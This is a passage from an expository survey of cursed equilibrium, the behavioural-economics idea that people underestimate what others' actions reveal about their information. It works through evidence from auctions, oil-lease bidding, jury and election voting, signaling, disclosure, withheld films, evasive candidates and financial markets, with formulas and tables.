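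These bidders used simple rules under which their bids rose with their signals along a few straight-line segments. Kagel and Richard show that such rules could have supported an equilibrium at least as profitable as the Bayesian Nash one, so limited ability to calculate can't alone explain the low earnings. The subjects' rules were also far from the best rules of this kind to use against the others' actual bids.

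Professional experience does not necessarily carry over to the laboratory. In an experiment that Dyer, Kagel and Levin published in 1989, managers of construction firms bid for an imaginary contract. The lowest bid won, so bidders risked winning because they had underestimated the cost. Thaler, writing about an earlier version, reports that the managers did no better or worse than students and lost money in both small and large groups.

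A construction firm that made such mistakes in every auction would soon fail. Dyer, Kagel and Levin think that the managers had learned rules of thumb that protected them in their own trade, without learning why the rules worked. In a laboratory that lacked the usual cues, they had to learn again how to bid. If this is right, a person's χ can vary between situations, and a low χ in a familiar market does not show that the same people would be careful in a new one.

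### Oil leases

The winner's curse got its name from the low returns of oil companies that bid for seabed leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Whether they overpaid depends partly on accounting. Thaler cites a study by Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen, who used a discount rate of 12.5 percent a year and calculated that companies lost $192,128 per lease on 1,223 leases from 1954 to 1969.

Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, instead used a discount rate of 5 percent after inflation and assumed that the companies expected oil prices to stay constant. For nearly the same leases, they found an average profit of $1.63 million in 1972 dollars.

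Companies can make a profit even if they bid poorly, so Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau calculated how much each bidder would have earned if it had multiplied all its bids by the same factor while its rivals' bids stayed the same. For 12 of 18 bidders, counting consortia and groups of small firms as one bidder each, the most profitable factor was below 1. (Eyster and Rabin give the number as 13.) The median factor was 0.80. Cutting its bids by 70 percent would have maximized Standard Oil of California's profit, raising it from $196 million to $358 million.

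This test relies on hindsight, and for some firms the result depended on one or two tracts. It also can't tell whether a firm ignored what winning reveals or misjudged the geology. Texaco would have lost an average of $1.18 million per tract even if it had won every tract it bid on. Its main problem was overestimating what the tracts were worth, whether or not it won them.

For most of the others, winning did come with bad news. If every bidder had won every tract it bid on, at its own bid, the average profit would have been $3.76 million. The average profit on the tracts bidders actually won was less than half that.

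Companies also lost money on average when seven or more of them bid for a tract in an unexplored area. This looks like the laboratory pattern, and Eyster and Rabin cite it as evidence that winning bids were too high. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau consider that explanation but find another equally plausible. A company has to bid before it knows how many others will. If it allows for an average number of rivals, it will bid too much when unusually many bid and too little when few do. Profits would then be lowest on the tracts with the most bidders even if all the companies were rational. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau could not explain the pattern by inexperience, because the gap in profits between tracts with many bidders and tracts with few was larger in later sales.

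A second dispute concerns *drainage leases*, which lie next to tracts where someone has already found oil or gas. The neighboring owner has drilled nearby and so knows more than other bidders. Eyster and Rabin report how the others fared in the auctions they won:

| | Average profit of winners without a neighboring tract | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No neighbor bid | −$2.69 million | $0.86 million |
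| A neighbor bid | $0.78 million | $2.64 million |
| All such wins | −$0.42 million | $1.76 million |

Hendricks and Porter (1988), in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, argue that equilibrium predicts this. In their model, the neighbor knows everything the other bidders know and more. The others lose money when the neighbor doesn't bid, usually because it knows the tract is worth little, and make money when they outbid it. These losses and gains balance out, so their expected profit is zero.

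Eyster and Rabin reply that the expected profit should be above zero if these bidders had any information of their own or had to pay to take part. They infer that χ was probably positive, although a loss of $0.42 million with such a large standard error is weak evidence by itself.

It therefore matters whether the bidders had information of their own. Hendricks and Porter tested whether these bidders' bids helped predict a tract's profits after accounting for the neighbors' bids. They concluded that the bids did not help significantly, because their test statistic of 3.22 was below the critical value they used, 3.71. But the 5 percent critical value for a test with 6 and 98 degrees of freedom is about 2.2, and 3.71 is the value for a test with those two numbers roughly reversed. Under the correct comparison, the bids did contain some information, which strengthens Eyster and Rabin's reply.

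Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) come closest to a field test of χ in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*. They studied 1,260 tracts in unexplored areas, where all the bidders had similar information, and focused on the 12 firms and consortia that bid most often. Instead of counting how many of these bid on each tract, they used bids on nearby tracts to estimate how many might have.

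Measured this way, competition made no significant difference to profits, which supports the earlier suggestion that companies did not know how many rivals they would face. The selection effect was still large. Among tracts that received the same bid from these firms, the ones they won were worth less than the average, by $2.73 million (in 1982 dollars) where there were at most six potential bidders and by $6.13 million where there were more. Most of the firms bid low enough to allow for this difference, but Texaco again did not.

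Hendricks and colleagues then tested whether firms' bids fit rational or fully cursed bidding. If a firm is maximizing its expected profit, one can infer from its bid and its chances of winning what it must think the tract is worth when it ties with its strongest rival. For a rational firm, this inferred value should equal the average value of tracts on which the firm and its strongest rival both made that bid. For a fully cursed firm, it should equal the average value of all tracts on which the firm made that bid, whatever its rivals did.

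The data rejected full cursedness for both groups of tracts. On the more competitive tracts, rational bidding fit well for bids between about $500,000 and $10 million, with some evidence against it outside that range. On the less competitive tracts, the data clearly rejected rational bidding at higher bids, where firms seemed to overestimate the tracts' value. Hendricks and colleagues warn that their test can wrongly reject rational bidding if firms knew things about the tracts that the researchers could not see.

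Hendricks and colleagues conclude that the companies were aware of the winner's curse and largely bid as equilibrium predicts. This is strong evidence against χ = 1 but much weaker evidence against, say, χ = 0.3. A partly cursed firm's implied value would lie between the two averages, which might explain the overbidding on the less competitive tracts. The same calculation could in principle be used to estimate χ, but Hendricks and colleagues tested only the two extremes. Eyster and Rabin predicted that a model fitted to the drainage auctions would give a χ above 0, but they did not fit one, and field estimates of χ remain hard to find.

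## What do cursed voters and jurors do?

A vote matters only if it is *pivotal*, meaning that it changes the outcome, just as a bid matters only if it wins. A voter who cares only about the outcome should therefore choose as if their vote were pivotal, however unlikely that is. A vote is pivotal only when the other votes split in a particular way, and if those voters had private information, the split is evidence about which outcome is better. Cursed voters know how often such splits occur but underestimate what they reveal.

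### Why a juror may vote against the evidence

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) applies this reasoning to juries. In the version that Eyster and Rabin use, a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each juror receives a private signal, "guilty" or "innocent", which is right with probability θ. The jurors vote simultaneously, and all want to convict if the probability of guilt is above q.

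Suppose that θ is 0.7, q is 0.5, and all three jurors must vote guilty to convict. A juror with an innocent signal at first thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. But her vote is pivotal only if both others vote guilty. If they vote according to their signals, there are two guilty signals against her innocent one, so the probability of guilt is 0.7 and she should vote guilty.

If every juror reasoned this way, they would all vote guilty whatever their signals, and the votes would carry no information. Each juror should then go back to following her own signal. In equilibrium, jurors with guilty signals always vote guilty, and jurors with innocent signals vote guilty with a probability σ* that leaves them indifferent between the two votes. For rational jurors, σ* is 0.31 in a group of three and 0.65 in a group of six.

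These votes undermine the usual argument that unanimity protects the innocent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that a larger jury can convict innocent defendants more often. With six rational jurors, a unanimity rule convicts 19 percent of innocent defendants and acquits 48 percent of guilty ones. A rule requiring four votes out of six, under which jurors vote according to their signals, convicts 7 percent of the innocent and acquits 26 percent of the guilty. Under unanimity, the share of innocent defendants convicted rises from 14 percent with three jurors to 19 percent with six, and approaches 23 percent as the jury grows.

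### How cursed jurors vote

By Lemma 1, a cursed juror's belief is a weighted average of what a rational juror would infer from being pivotal and what the juror's own signal suggests. Let p be the probability of guilt that a rational juror with an innocent signal would infer. The cursed juror is indifferent when

(1 − χ)p + χ(1 − θ) = q.

Solving for p and writing the result as odds gives

p/(1 − p) = [q − (1 − θ)χ] / [1 − q − θχ].

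These odds also depend on how the others vote. Another juror votes guilty with probability θ + (1 − θ)σ if the defendant is guilty, and (1 − θ) + θσ if the defendant is innocent. Under unanimity with N jurors, a vote is pivotal when all N − 1 others vote guilty, so

p/(1 − p) = [(1 − θ)/θ] · {[θ + (1 − θ)σ] / [(1 − θ) + θσ]}ᴺ⁻¹.

The first factor comes from the juror's own innocent signal and the second from the others' guilty votes. Setting the two expressions for the odds equal and solving for σ gives

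σ* = [θz − (1 − θ)] / [θ − (1 − θ)z],

where z is the (N − 1)th root of

[(1 − θ)/θ] · [1 − q − θχ] / [q − (1 − θ)χ].

σ* is zero if the formula gives a negative number or the expression under the root is negative. The table shows the results for θ = 0.7 and q = 0.5.

| χ | σ* with three jurors | σ* with six jurors | Innocent defendants convicted by six | Guilty defendants convicted by six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
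| 0 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 19% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 10% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.41 | 4% | 31% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 12% |

To find the χ at which σ* first reaches zero, set z equal to (1 − θ)/θ. The others are then voting their signals. With three jurors, a rational juror would infer a probability of guilt of 0.7, so the cursed belief is 0.7(1 − χ) + 0.3χ, which falls to one half at χ = 0.50. With six jurors, there are five guilty signals against one innocent signal, and the rational belief is about 0.967. The cursed belief then reaches one half only at a χ of about 0.70. (Eyster and Rabin also print an inequality for this cutoff, but it does not follow from their formula for σ*. It would put the cutoff for three jurors at 0.70 as well.)

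Under unanimity, cursed jurors convict fewer innocent people than rational jurors do, but they also let many more guilty people go. With six jurors, the share of wrong verdicts rises from 34 percent when jurors are rational (χ = 0) to 44 percent when they are fully cursed (χ = 1). When jurors are fully cursed, requiring more votes to convict protects the innocent, as intuition suggests. Requiring six votes instead of four reduces convictions of the innocent from 7 percent to 0.1 percent, whereas with rational jurors it raises them to 19 percent.

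### Juries in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the model with groups of three or six students at Caltech. Each group's urn was equally likely to contain seven red balls and three blue or three red and seven blue.

Each student privately drew one ball, put it back and voted for an urn. Each member of the group earned 50 cents if the group's decision was right and 5 cents if it was wrong. In the model's terms, θ was 0.7 and q was 0.5.

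The groups decided by majority or by unanimity. Cursedness changes the predicted vote in only two situations, those of a juror with an innocent signal in a unanimous group of three or of six. Eyster and Rabin compare the predictions with the votes:

| Jurors, under unanimity | Guilty votes predicted at χ = 0 | Guilty votes predicted at χ = 1 | Guilty votes observed | Best vote, given how others voted |
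|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 0% | 36% | Innocent |
| 6 | 65% | 0% | 48% | Guilty |

Fully cursed jurors (χ = 1) would never vote guilty on an innocent signal, but some jurors did, so clearly not all of them were fully cursed. Guarnaschelli and colleagues interpret the votes as evidence of strategic voting, roughly in line with Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model.

The three-person result also counts against partial cursedness. Cursed jurors should vote guilty less often than rational ones, but these students did so more often. Because so many jurors with innocent signals voted guilty, a pivotal juror with an innocent signal should have thought guilt slightly less likely than innocence, and a cursed juror would have thought it even less likely. Eyster and Rabin calculate that jurors would have been indifferent only at χ = −0.17, which has no meaning in the theory. Some of these votes may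 have been mistakes, since 14 percent of jurors with innocent signals also voted guilty under majority rule, where the theory predicts no such votes at any χ.

In groups of six, the students voted guilty too rarely, as cursedness predicts. A rational juror would have seen that a guilty vote was the better choice, and a juror would need a χ of 0.32 to be indifferent between the two votes. Eyster and Rabin add that 52 percent of jurors made this error, which reduced the chance of a correct verdict by 3 percentage points. In groups of three, 36 percent made an error that reduced it by 2 points. Theories in which people make more harmful errors less often predict the opposite pattern. But 52 percent is also close to what students would produce by guessing, and the problem is harder with six jurors. Eyster and Rabin conclude that the data provide little support for cursedness.

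The votes also cast doubt on the warning about unanimity. A group of six voting at these students' average rates would convict roughly 6 percent of innocent defendants under unanimity and 16 percent under majority rule, compared with 19 and 7 percent in the rational equilibrium. Cursedness can explain part of the gap between the students and the rational equilibrium under unanimity, but none of the gap under majority rule.

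Real jurors don't know exactly how accurate their impressions are. In an experiment, Li and Suzuki (2015), *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, found that subjects could still vote strategically when they weren't told how accurate their signals were. Real jurors also talk before they vote. Coughlan, in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, defends unanimity by adding communication and mistrials to the model. Communication helps rational jurors who share a goal, because they can tell each other their signals. It might not help cursed jurors, because reporting a signal is itself an action, and a fully cursed juror, taken literally, would learn nothing from it.

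### Large elections

When voters are rational, the voting rule matters less in a large election than one might expect. Suppose that a proposition needs 80 percent of the vote, and that each voter has a signal about whether it is good, which is right 70 percent of the time. If everyone voted according to their signal, even a good proposition would get only 70 percent and fail. But a rational voter with a bad signal would realize that their vote changes the result only if about 80 percent of the others vote yes, which would be almost conclusive evidence that the proposition is good. Some voters with bad signals therefore vote yes.

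Rational voters with bad signals vote yes often enough that an 80 percent yes vote is about equally likely for good and bad propositions. In a very large electorate, this happens when 58 percent of them vote yes. A good proposition then gets about 87 percent of the vote and a bad one about 71 percent, so the 80 percent rule passes the good proposition and rejects the bad one. Eyster and Rabin show that rational voters adjust in this way to any threshold between one half and unanimity.

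Sufficiently cursed voters don't adjust. However strong the evidence from being pivotal, a voter with a bad signal never thinks the proposition is good with probability above

(1 − χ) · 1 + χ(1 − θ) = 1 − θχ.

Suppose a proposition needs 80 percent of the vote to pass, and everyone else in a large electorate votes their signal. A voter with a bad signal then believes that, if her vote is decisive, the proposition is good with probability 1 − χθ, where χ is her degree of cursedness and θ is the accuracy of her signal. She votes no if this is below q, the probability she requires to vote yes. This happens when χ is above (1 − q)/θ, or about 0.71 when q is 0.5 and θ is 0.7. Above that cutoff, everyone votes their signal, so good propositions get about 70 percent of the vote and bad ones about 30 percent. The 80 percent rule therefore rejects every proposition, while a two-thirds rule would pass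 the good ones and reject the bad ones.

In the limit of a large electorate, the theory predicts that cursed voters do as well as rational ones until χ reaches the cutoff, at which point some voting rules fail completely. Below the cutoff, a voter with χ = 0.3 needs somewhat stronger evidence than a rational voter before voting against their signal, but in a huge electorate a tiny change in how people vote is enough to provide it.

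### Voters with no information

In 1996, Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that an uninformed voter may prefer to abstain even when voting costs nothing, and they called the reason the *swing voter's curse*. Suppose that candidate A is the better of two candidates with probability 0.6. One voter knows who is better, a second does not, and both want the better candidate to win. A coin toss settles ties.

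If the uninformed voter abstains, the better candidate always wins. A vote for A affects the result only when the informed voter chooses B, which is when B is the better candidate. Voting for A therefore reduces the better candidate's chance of winning from 100 percent to 80 percent.

A fully cursed voter thinks the informed voter chooses A 60 percent of the time, regardless of which candidate is better. To her, the probability of the right result seems to be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 if she abstains and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56 if she votes for A. A partly cursed voter votes for A if 0.04χ > 0.20(1 − χ), or χ > 5/6.

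If a partisan who always votes for A joins the election, the uninformed voter should vote for B, even though A is more likely to be better. Voting for B cancels the partisan's vote and leaves the decision to the informed voter. An uninformed voter with χ above 5/6 votes for A instead, so A always wins.

*The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2010) reports the first experiment on this problem, which varied the share of partisans and the prior probabilities. Subjects acted as if they were aware of the curse and adjusted their votes to compensate. The adjustment was incomplete and differed between individuals, but turnout, margins of victory and the quality of decisions closely followed the rational predictions.

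This is strong evidence that not everyone is fully cursed, but weaker evidence against moderate values of χ. In the example above, a voter with χ = 0.8 behaves exactly like a rational one. Incomplete adjustment could come from a minority of very cursed voters, or from people who find it hard to imagine being pivotal. Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa examined this distinction in a later voting experiment.

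### Leaving the decision to a better-informed jury

Cursedness can also make people reluctant to let others decide. Eyster and Rabin give the example of a grand jury, which decides whether a case goes to trial. Suppose the defendant is guilty with probability 0.2, a trial would reveal the truth, and both kinds of wrong verdict are equally bad. A rational grand jury always indicts, because the trial jury will convict only if the defendant is guilty.

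A fully cursed grand jury correctly expects a trial to end in conviction 20 percent of the time, but thinks conviction is unrelated to guilt. It therefore believes that a trial would produce the wrong verdict with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, while dropping the case would be wrong with probability 0.2. So it drops the case for fear of convicting an innocent person. A grand jury does the same whenever χ is above 0.625. Eyster and Rabin suggest that managers may hesitate to delegate for the same reason, even to people who share their preferences exactly.

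## What do cursed audiences infer from signals and from silence?

In some games, an informed player, the *sender*, acts first, and an uninformed *receiver* sees the action and responds. An employer can see that an applicant has a degree, and a voter can see that a candidate has dodged a question, whereas a juror has to imagine how the other jurors voted. A cursed receiver underestimates how much the action reveals about the sender. This changes the sender's behavior too, because the sender acts to influence what the receiver believes.

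### Paying to look good

A *costly signal* is an action a sender takes, at a cost, to show their type. (In auctions and voting, "signal" meant a piece of private evidence.) In Eyster and Rabin's example, the sender is equally likely to be good or bad and chooses whether to signal, which costs a good sender c_g and a bad sender a larger amount, c_b. The receiver then decides how much to invest in the sender, investing more when the sender seems more likely to be good.

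Suppose that the sender's benefit, before any cost, is the probability the receiver assigns to the sender being good. If only good senders signal, a rational receiver knows every sender's type, so signaling raises the benefit from 0 to 1. This *separation* of the two types is an equilibrium only if the signal's cost is at most 1 for good senders and at least 1 for bad senders (c_g ≤ 1 ≤ c_b).

By Lemma 1, a cursed receiver mixes the correct inference with the original even odds. A sender who pays then seems to be good with probability (1 − χ) · 1 + χ · ½ = 1 − χ/2, and one who doesn't pay seems to be good with probability χ/2. The gain from paying shrinks to

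(1 − χ/2) − χ/2 = 1 − χ,

and separation requires c_g ≤ 1 − χ ≤ c_b. The table shows what happens when the costs are 0.3 and 0.6 and the receiver expects only good senders to pay.

| χ | Chance that a sender who pays seems good | Chance that a sender who doesn't pay seems good | Gain from paying | Who wants to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1.0 | Both types |
| 0.2 | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | Both types |
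| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 0.5 | Good senders only |
| 0.8 | 60% | 40% | 0.2 | Neither type |

Good and bad senders separate when χ is between 0.4 and 0.7. With a rational receiver, bad senders would rather pay 0.6 than be recognized, so separation fails. A moderately cursed receiver doesn't fully infer that a sender who doesn't pay is bad, so bad senders no longer gain enough from imitating good ones to justify the payment. When χ is above 0.7, the receiver infers so little from the signal that good senders stop paying too.

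Cursedness can therefore create signaling as well as destroy it. If the signal lowered bad senders' payoffs by 1.2, cursedness could only destroy signaling, because separation would already work with a rational receiver and would still fail once χ rose above 0.7.

The receiver can benefit from being cursed. Eyster and Rabin assume that the right investment is 1 in a good sender and 0 in a bad one, and that the receiver's loss is the square of the error. When χ = 0.5 and the senders separate, the receiver invests 0.75 in good senders and 0.25 in bad ones, for a loss of 0.0625 in either case. In the best equilibrium for a rational receiver, bad senders send the signal two-thirds of the time, and the receiver's average loss is 0.20. The cursed receiver misjudges every sender but invests more accurately on average, because the senders' behavior is more informative.

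Education is the standard example of a costly signal. In Michael Spence's job market model, education doesn't raise a worker's productivity but costs able workers less, so they can use it to show their ability. *Cursed Job Market Signaling* (Lin and Tan, 2025) finds that workers get less education as players become more cursed. Lin and Tan interpret this as cursedness making communication more efficient, but only if the signal can take enough different values.

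The example above suggests why that condition matters. Suppose senders can buy any amount of the signal, at 0.3 per unit for good senders and 0.6 for bad ones. A good sender then needs to buy only enough to deter bad ones, which is (1 − χ)/0.6 units. This amount falls from 1.67 units with a rational receiver to 0.83 at χ = 0.5, and good senders can still separate themselves from bad ones at every χ below 1. With a single all-or-nothing signal, good senders can't buy less as χ rises. Lin and Tan also re-examined a job-market experiment published by Kübler, Müller and Normann in 2008 and found that it supports their theory.

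### Why silence should give everything away

Some senders can prove what they know at no cost and only have to decide whether to. Eyster and Rabin model this with politicians who won't lie to voters but don't feel obliged to tell them everything. Their example is George W. Bush, who said in the 2000 presidential campaign that he had not used cocaine in the past 25 years but refused to discuss earlier years.

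In their *revelation game*, the sender's type t measures how late in life the sender last did something disreputable, and is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The sender either reveals t truthfully or stays silent. The receiver then estimates t, and the sender wants the estimate to be as low as possible.

With a rational receiver, every type reveals. If only types below some cutoff r revealed, the silent types would lie between r and 1, and the receiver would estimate t at (1 + r)/2. A sender whose type is just above r would then do better to reveal it. This is true for every r below 1, so silence *unravels* from the best type to the worst. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

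A cursed receiver's estimate for a silent sender is partly the average of all types, which is ½:

χ · ½ + (1 − χ) · (1 + r)/2 = ½ + (1 − χ)r/2.

At the cutoff, the sender is indifferent between revealing r and getting this estimate. Setting the two equal gives

r = 1/(1 + χ).

Types below r reveal, and the rest stay silent.

| χ | Share of senders who stay silent | Receiver's estimate of a silent sender | True average of silent senders |
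|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | – |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Unraveling is complete only if the receiver is fully rational. Even at χ = 0.1, the roughly 9 percent of senders with the least favorable information stay silent.

The definition of cursed equilibrium does not strictly cover this game, because each type has a different true statement available to it. Eyster and Rabin therefore assume that even a cursed receiver believes a sender who reveals t. Under this assumption, a fully cursed receiver learns t when the sender discloses it but infers nothing when the sender stays silent.

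### Sellers who concealed what they were selling

Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey tested unraveling in 1989. In each round, four sellers each had an object worth between 1 and 125 cents, with every whole number equally likely. The sellers knew the values and could reveal or conceal them, but not lie. Four bidders then competed for the objects in first-price auctions. Bidders prefer higher values, so sellers with valuable objects should reveal their values and only those with poor ones should conceal them.

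Eyster and Rabin summarize the results of 60 rounds, with three groups of students:

| | Objects offered | Objects concealed | Average value of concealed objects | Average winning bid for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 240 | 85 | 31 cents | 39 cents |
| After a group's first ten rounds | 120 | 32 | 23 cents | 27 cents |

Winning bids for objects of known value were close to that value, so the students could bid sensibly when they had nothing to infer. They overpaid for concealed objects, which is a winner's curse by the strict definition. Experience reduced the overpayment but did not eliminate it. The table implies that in the first ten rounds sellers concealed 44 percent of the objects and buyers overpaid by about 10 cents, while in later rounds sellers concealed 27 percent and buyers overpaid by 4 cents.

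The sellers also made a mistake. Since concealed objects sold for 39 cents on average, only sellers whose objects were worth less than that should have concealed them. The concealed objects would then have been worth about 20 cents on average, instead of the actual 31. Eyster and Rabin infer that sellers thought bidders were more cursed than they were.

The bidders' degree of cursedness is harder to estimate. In equilibrium, competition pushes the price up to what bidders think an object is worth. Since the average of all objects is 63 cents, a price of 39 cents for objects worth 31 would then imply a χ of only 0.25. Eyster and Rabin instead assume that each bidder responded as well as possible, given their χ, to the bids that rivals actually made. Such a bidder bids less than they think the object is worth, so the same bids imply a higher χ. The estimated χ was between 0.6 and 1 for six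 of the 12 bidders and between 1.4 and 2 for the other six.

These estimates also seem to contain a slip. Their formula uses 38.8 cents as the average value of concealed objects, but the same paper reports that average as 31 cents. The 38.8 figure looks like the average winning bid. Using 31 would move every estimate closer to 1, giving a range of about 0.7 to 1.7. Half the bidders' estimates would still exceed the theory's maximum, perhaps because people tend to bid too much in first-price auctions even when values are private.

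In a newer experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had subjects play a simple disclosure game and asked them what they expected the other players to do. Senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were correct. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about senders who disclosed nothing, and they acted on their mistaken beliefs.

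The receivers' stated beliefs make it less likely that they understood what silence meant but responded carelessly. Jin and colleagues found this lack of skepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. A receiver who keeps learning what silent senders were hiding has a good chance of discovering the mistake.

### Films that critics did not see

Film studios usually show a film to critics before its release, but they sometimes withhold it, typically when it is bad. If moviegoers understood this, withholding a film would gain the studio nothing. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films in the United States and found that withholding a film was associated with 10 to 30 percent more domestic revenue.

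That comparison controls for the ratings critics gave the films after release, and for factors such as budget, advertising and genre. But it is not an experiment, because studios choose which films to withhold and may choose those with the most to gain. A bad film with a wonderful trailer might do well regardless of critics. If that explained the result, we would expect studios to gain most from withholding films they had marketed heavily, but heavy marketing went with lower revenue for withheld films.

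Two other findings suggest that moviegoers expected too much of withheld films. IMDb users rated these films about half a point lower out of 10 than films of similar quality that critics had seen in advance. The revenue gain was smaller abroad, particularly in Mexico, where films often opened after the American reviews had appeared.

*Cognitive hierarchy* theory could also explain these findings. It assumes that people differ in how many steps of strategic reasoning they take. A moviegoer who takes none thinks a withheld film is of average quality, as a fully cursed moviegoer does. In *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), the same three economists compare this theory with a rational benchmark in which moviegoers assume that withheld films are the worst possible. In that benchmark, studios withhold films only because of random influences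 on their decisions.

| | 2000–2005 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of films withheld | 6% | 18% |
| Gain in opening-weekend revenue, estimated from the data | 5.9% | 30.1% |
| Gain predicted by the rational benchmark | −10.1% | −7.5% |
| Gain predicted by cognitive hierarchy theory | 10.5% | 17.7% |

The benchmark predicts the wrong sign in both periods, though the 5.9 percent gain in the earlier period is too small to distinguish from zero. Cognitive hierarchy theory does better, but its estimate of how far moviegoers reasoned in the earlier period is imprecise, at 1.6 steps with a standard error of 9.9. The estimate for the later period is zero steps.

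Brown and colleagues also tried a version that they relate to cursed equilibrium, in which moviegoers can hold any belief about withheld films and studios know that belief. This version fit the later period less well than cognitive hierarchy theory, but the cognitive hierarchy model has an advantage because it lets studios be wrong about moviegoers.

Applied to films ranked by quality, the revelation game predicts that studios will withhold a share χ/(1 + χ) of them. The 18 percent that studios withheld in the later period would imply a χ of 0.22. Yet moviegoers in those years seem to have treated a withheld film as average, which implies a χ of 1. Studios should then have withheld half of their films. The two estimates can't both be right if studios predict moviegoers' behavior correctly, as cursed equilibrium requires. Brown and colleagues think studios withheld too few films but were quickly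 learning how naive their audience was.

They find it harder to explain why moviegoers didn't learn. Their preferred explanation, which they say they can't prove, is that people aged 12 to 24 buy a third of all tickets, so inexperienced moviegoers keep arriving.

Many moviegoers may not notice that reviews are missing, and Brown and colleagues expect that surveys would show this. These people would behave exactly like fully cursed moviegoers, but because of inattention rather than a failure to work out why a studio might avoid critics. The laboratory evidence is stronger on this point, because a buyer bidding for a concealed object will almost certainly notice that the seller has concealed it.

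### Candidates who take no position

Political candidates often avoid saying what they would do in office. *Are Voters Cursed When Politicians Conceal Policy Preferences?* (Szembrot, 2017) applies cursed equilibrium to this behavior. In the model, two candidates from opposite sides compete for a centrist voter. Each candidate is a centrist, a moderate or an extremist, and will carry out their preferred policy if elected. They can announce that policy truthfully or say nothing.

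If voters are rational, only extremists stay silent, because moderates don't want voters to take them for extremists. To see how cursedness changes this, suppose that half of all candidates are centrists, 40 percent are moderates and 10 percent are extremists. The voter loses 0 if a centrist wins, 1 if a moderate wins and 2 if an extremist wins, so a random candidate would cost her 0.6 on average. If only extremists stay silent, a cursed voter expects a silent candidate to cost her

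(1 − χ) · 2 + χ · 0.6 = 2 − 1.4χ.

This is less than 1 when χ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. The voter then prefers a silent candidate to a declared moderate, so moderates stop declaring themselves. Once they are silent too, the voter's average loss from a silent candidate falls to 1.2. A cursed voter expects a loss of 1.2 − 0.6χ, which is less than 1 when χ is above 1/3. When χ is between 1/3 and 5/7, moderates declare themselves in one equilibrium and stay silent in another.

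Moderates would be better off with rational voters, even though they stay silent to win over cursed ones. Their silence makes extremists on the other side harder to identify, so those extremists win more often, which also leaves the centrist voter worse off.

The result requires that a random candidate be better for the voter than a declared moderate. Otherwise, no amount of cursedness will make silence attractive. Szembrot finds this condition plausible because only 8 percent of Americans who gave their ideology in a 2012 survey called themselves extremely liberal or extremely conservative, but politicians may be less moderate than the public. If candidates can make binding promises, risk-averse candidates all promise the centrist policy, and cursedness makes no difference.

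Szembrot also reports that cursedness does not produce this kind of silence when policy can vary continuously, as a tax rate can. This is a little surprising, because some types stay silent in Eyster and Rabin's revelation game even though the range of types is continuous. But the games differ, since her candidates compete with each other and care about who wins.

Vagueness can win votes for other reasons. In the model in *Ambiguous Platforms and Correlated Preferences*, candidates don't know what the electorate wants and voters see candidates as similar to themselves, so an ambiguous candidate can attract voters from both ends of the spectrum. In the paper's laboratory experiment, candidates often chose ambiguous platforms and gained notable support. The success of vague candidates is therefore weak evidence of cursedness unless we know what voters infer from the vagueness.

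In *Experimental study of cursed equilibrium in a signaling game*, Szembrot (2017) had subjects act as voters and choose between candidates who had either announced their policy or taken no position. She estimated how cursed the voters were from the choices they made when a computer program played the candidates. About 32 percent of the choices fitted correct inference, 32 percent fitted no inference, and 36 percent fell in between.

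Szembrot argues that, because these candidates were programmed, doubts about other people's rationality can't explain the result. That counts against the idea that voters ignore silence because they think politicians act foolishly. She also found that the errors did not fit a common model of random mistakes, in which people make an error less often the more it would reduce their payoff.

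## What happens in financial markets when traders neglect what prices reveal?

A trader in a large market usually sees only a price, which depends on what everyone else knows, whereas a moviegoer or a voter tries to infer what one informed sender knows. In a *rational-expectations equilibrium*, the standard model of such a market, traders understand how the price depends on everyone's information and use the price to infer what the others know.

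Suppose a share pays 100 + e + z dollars, where e and z are both zero on average. Nobody can foresee z, but three traders each receive a signal equal to e plus an error. The standard deviation of e and of each error is $10. The signals are 12, 6 and 0.

Someone who knew all three signals would weight them and the starting estimate of zero equally, estimating e at (0 + 12 + 6 + 0)/4 = 4.5. The rational-expectations price is therefore $104.50. The trader with the signal of 12 can work out from this price that the three signals add up to 18, so the price already reflects the good news. All three traders value the share at $104.50, and none has a reason to trade.

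Investors trade a great deal. Kenneth French told the American Finance Association in 2008 that turnover in the previous year had been 215 percent, so investors had replaced their combined portfolio more than twice. Some trade to raise cash or spread risk, but many economists doubt that these motives explain so much trading. Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos (2019), in *Financial markets where traders neglect the informational content of prices*, offer another explanation, that some traders do not fully appreciate what prices convey about others' information.

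### What a cursed trader buys

A fully cursed trader treats the price only as the cost of a share. With a signal of 12, this trader puts e halfway between 0 and 12, values the share at $106, and wants to buy at any lower price. A partly cursed trader mixes this estimate with the rational one. Eyster and colleagues assume that all the uncertain quantities follow normal distributions and that traders' willingness to take risks does not depend on their wealth. The number of shares a trader buys is then

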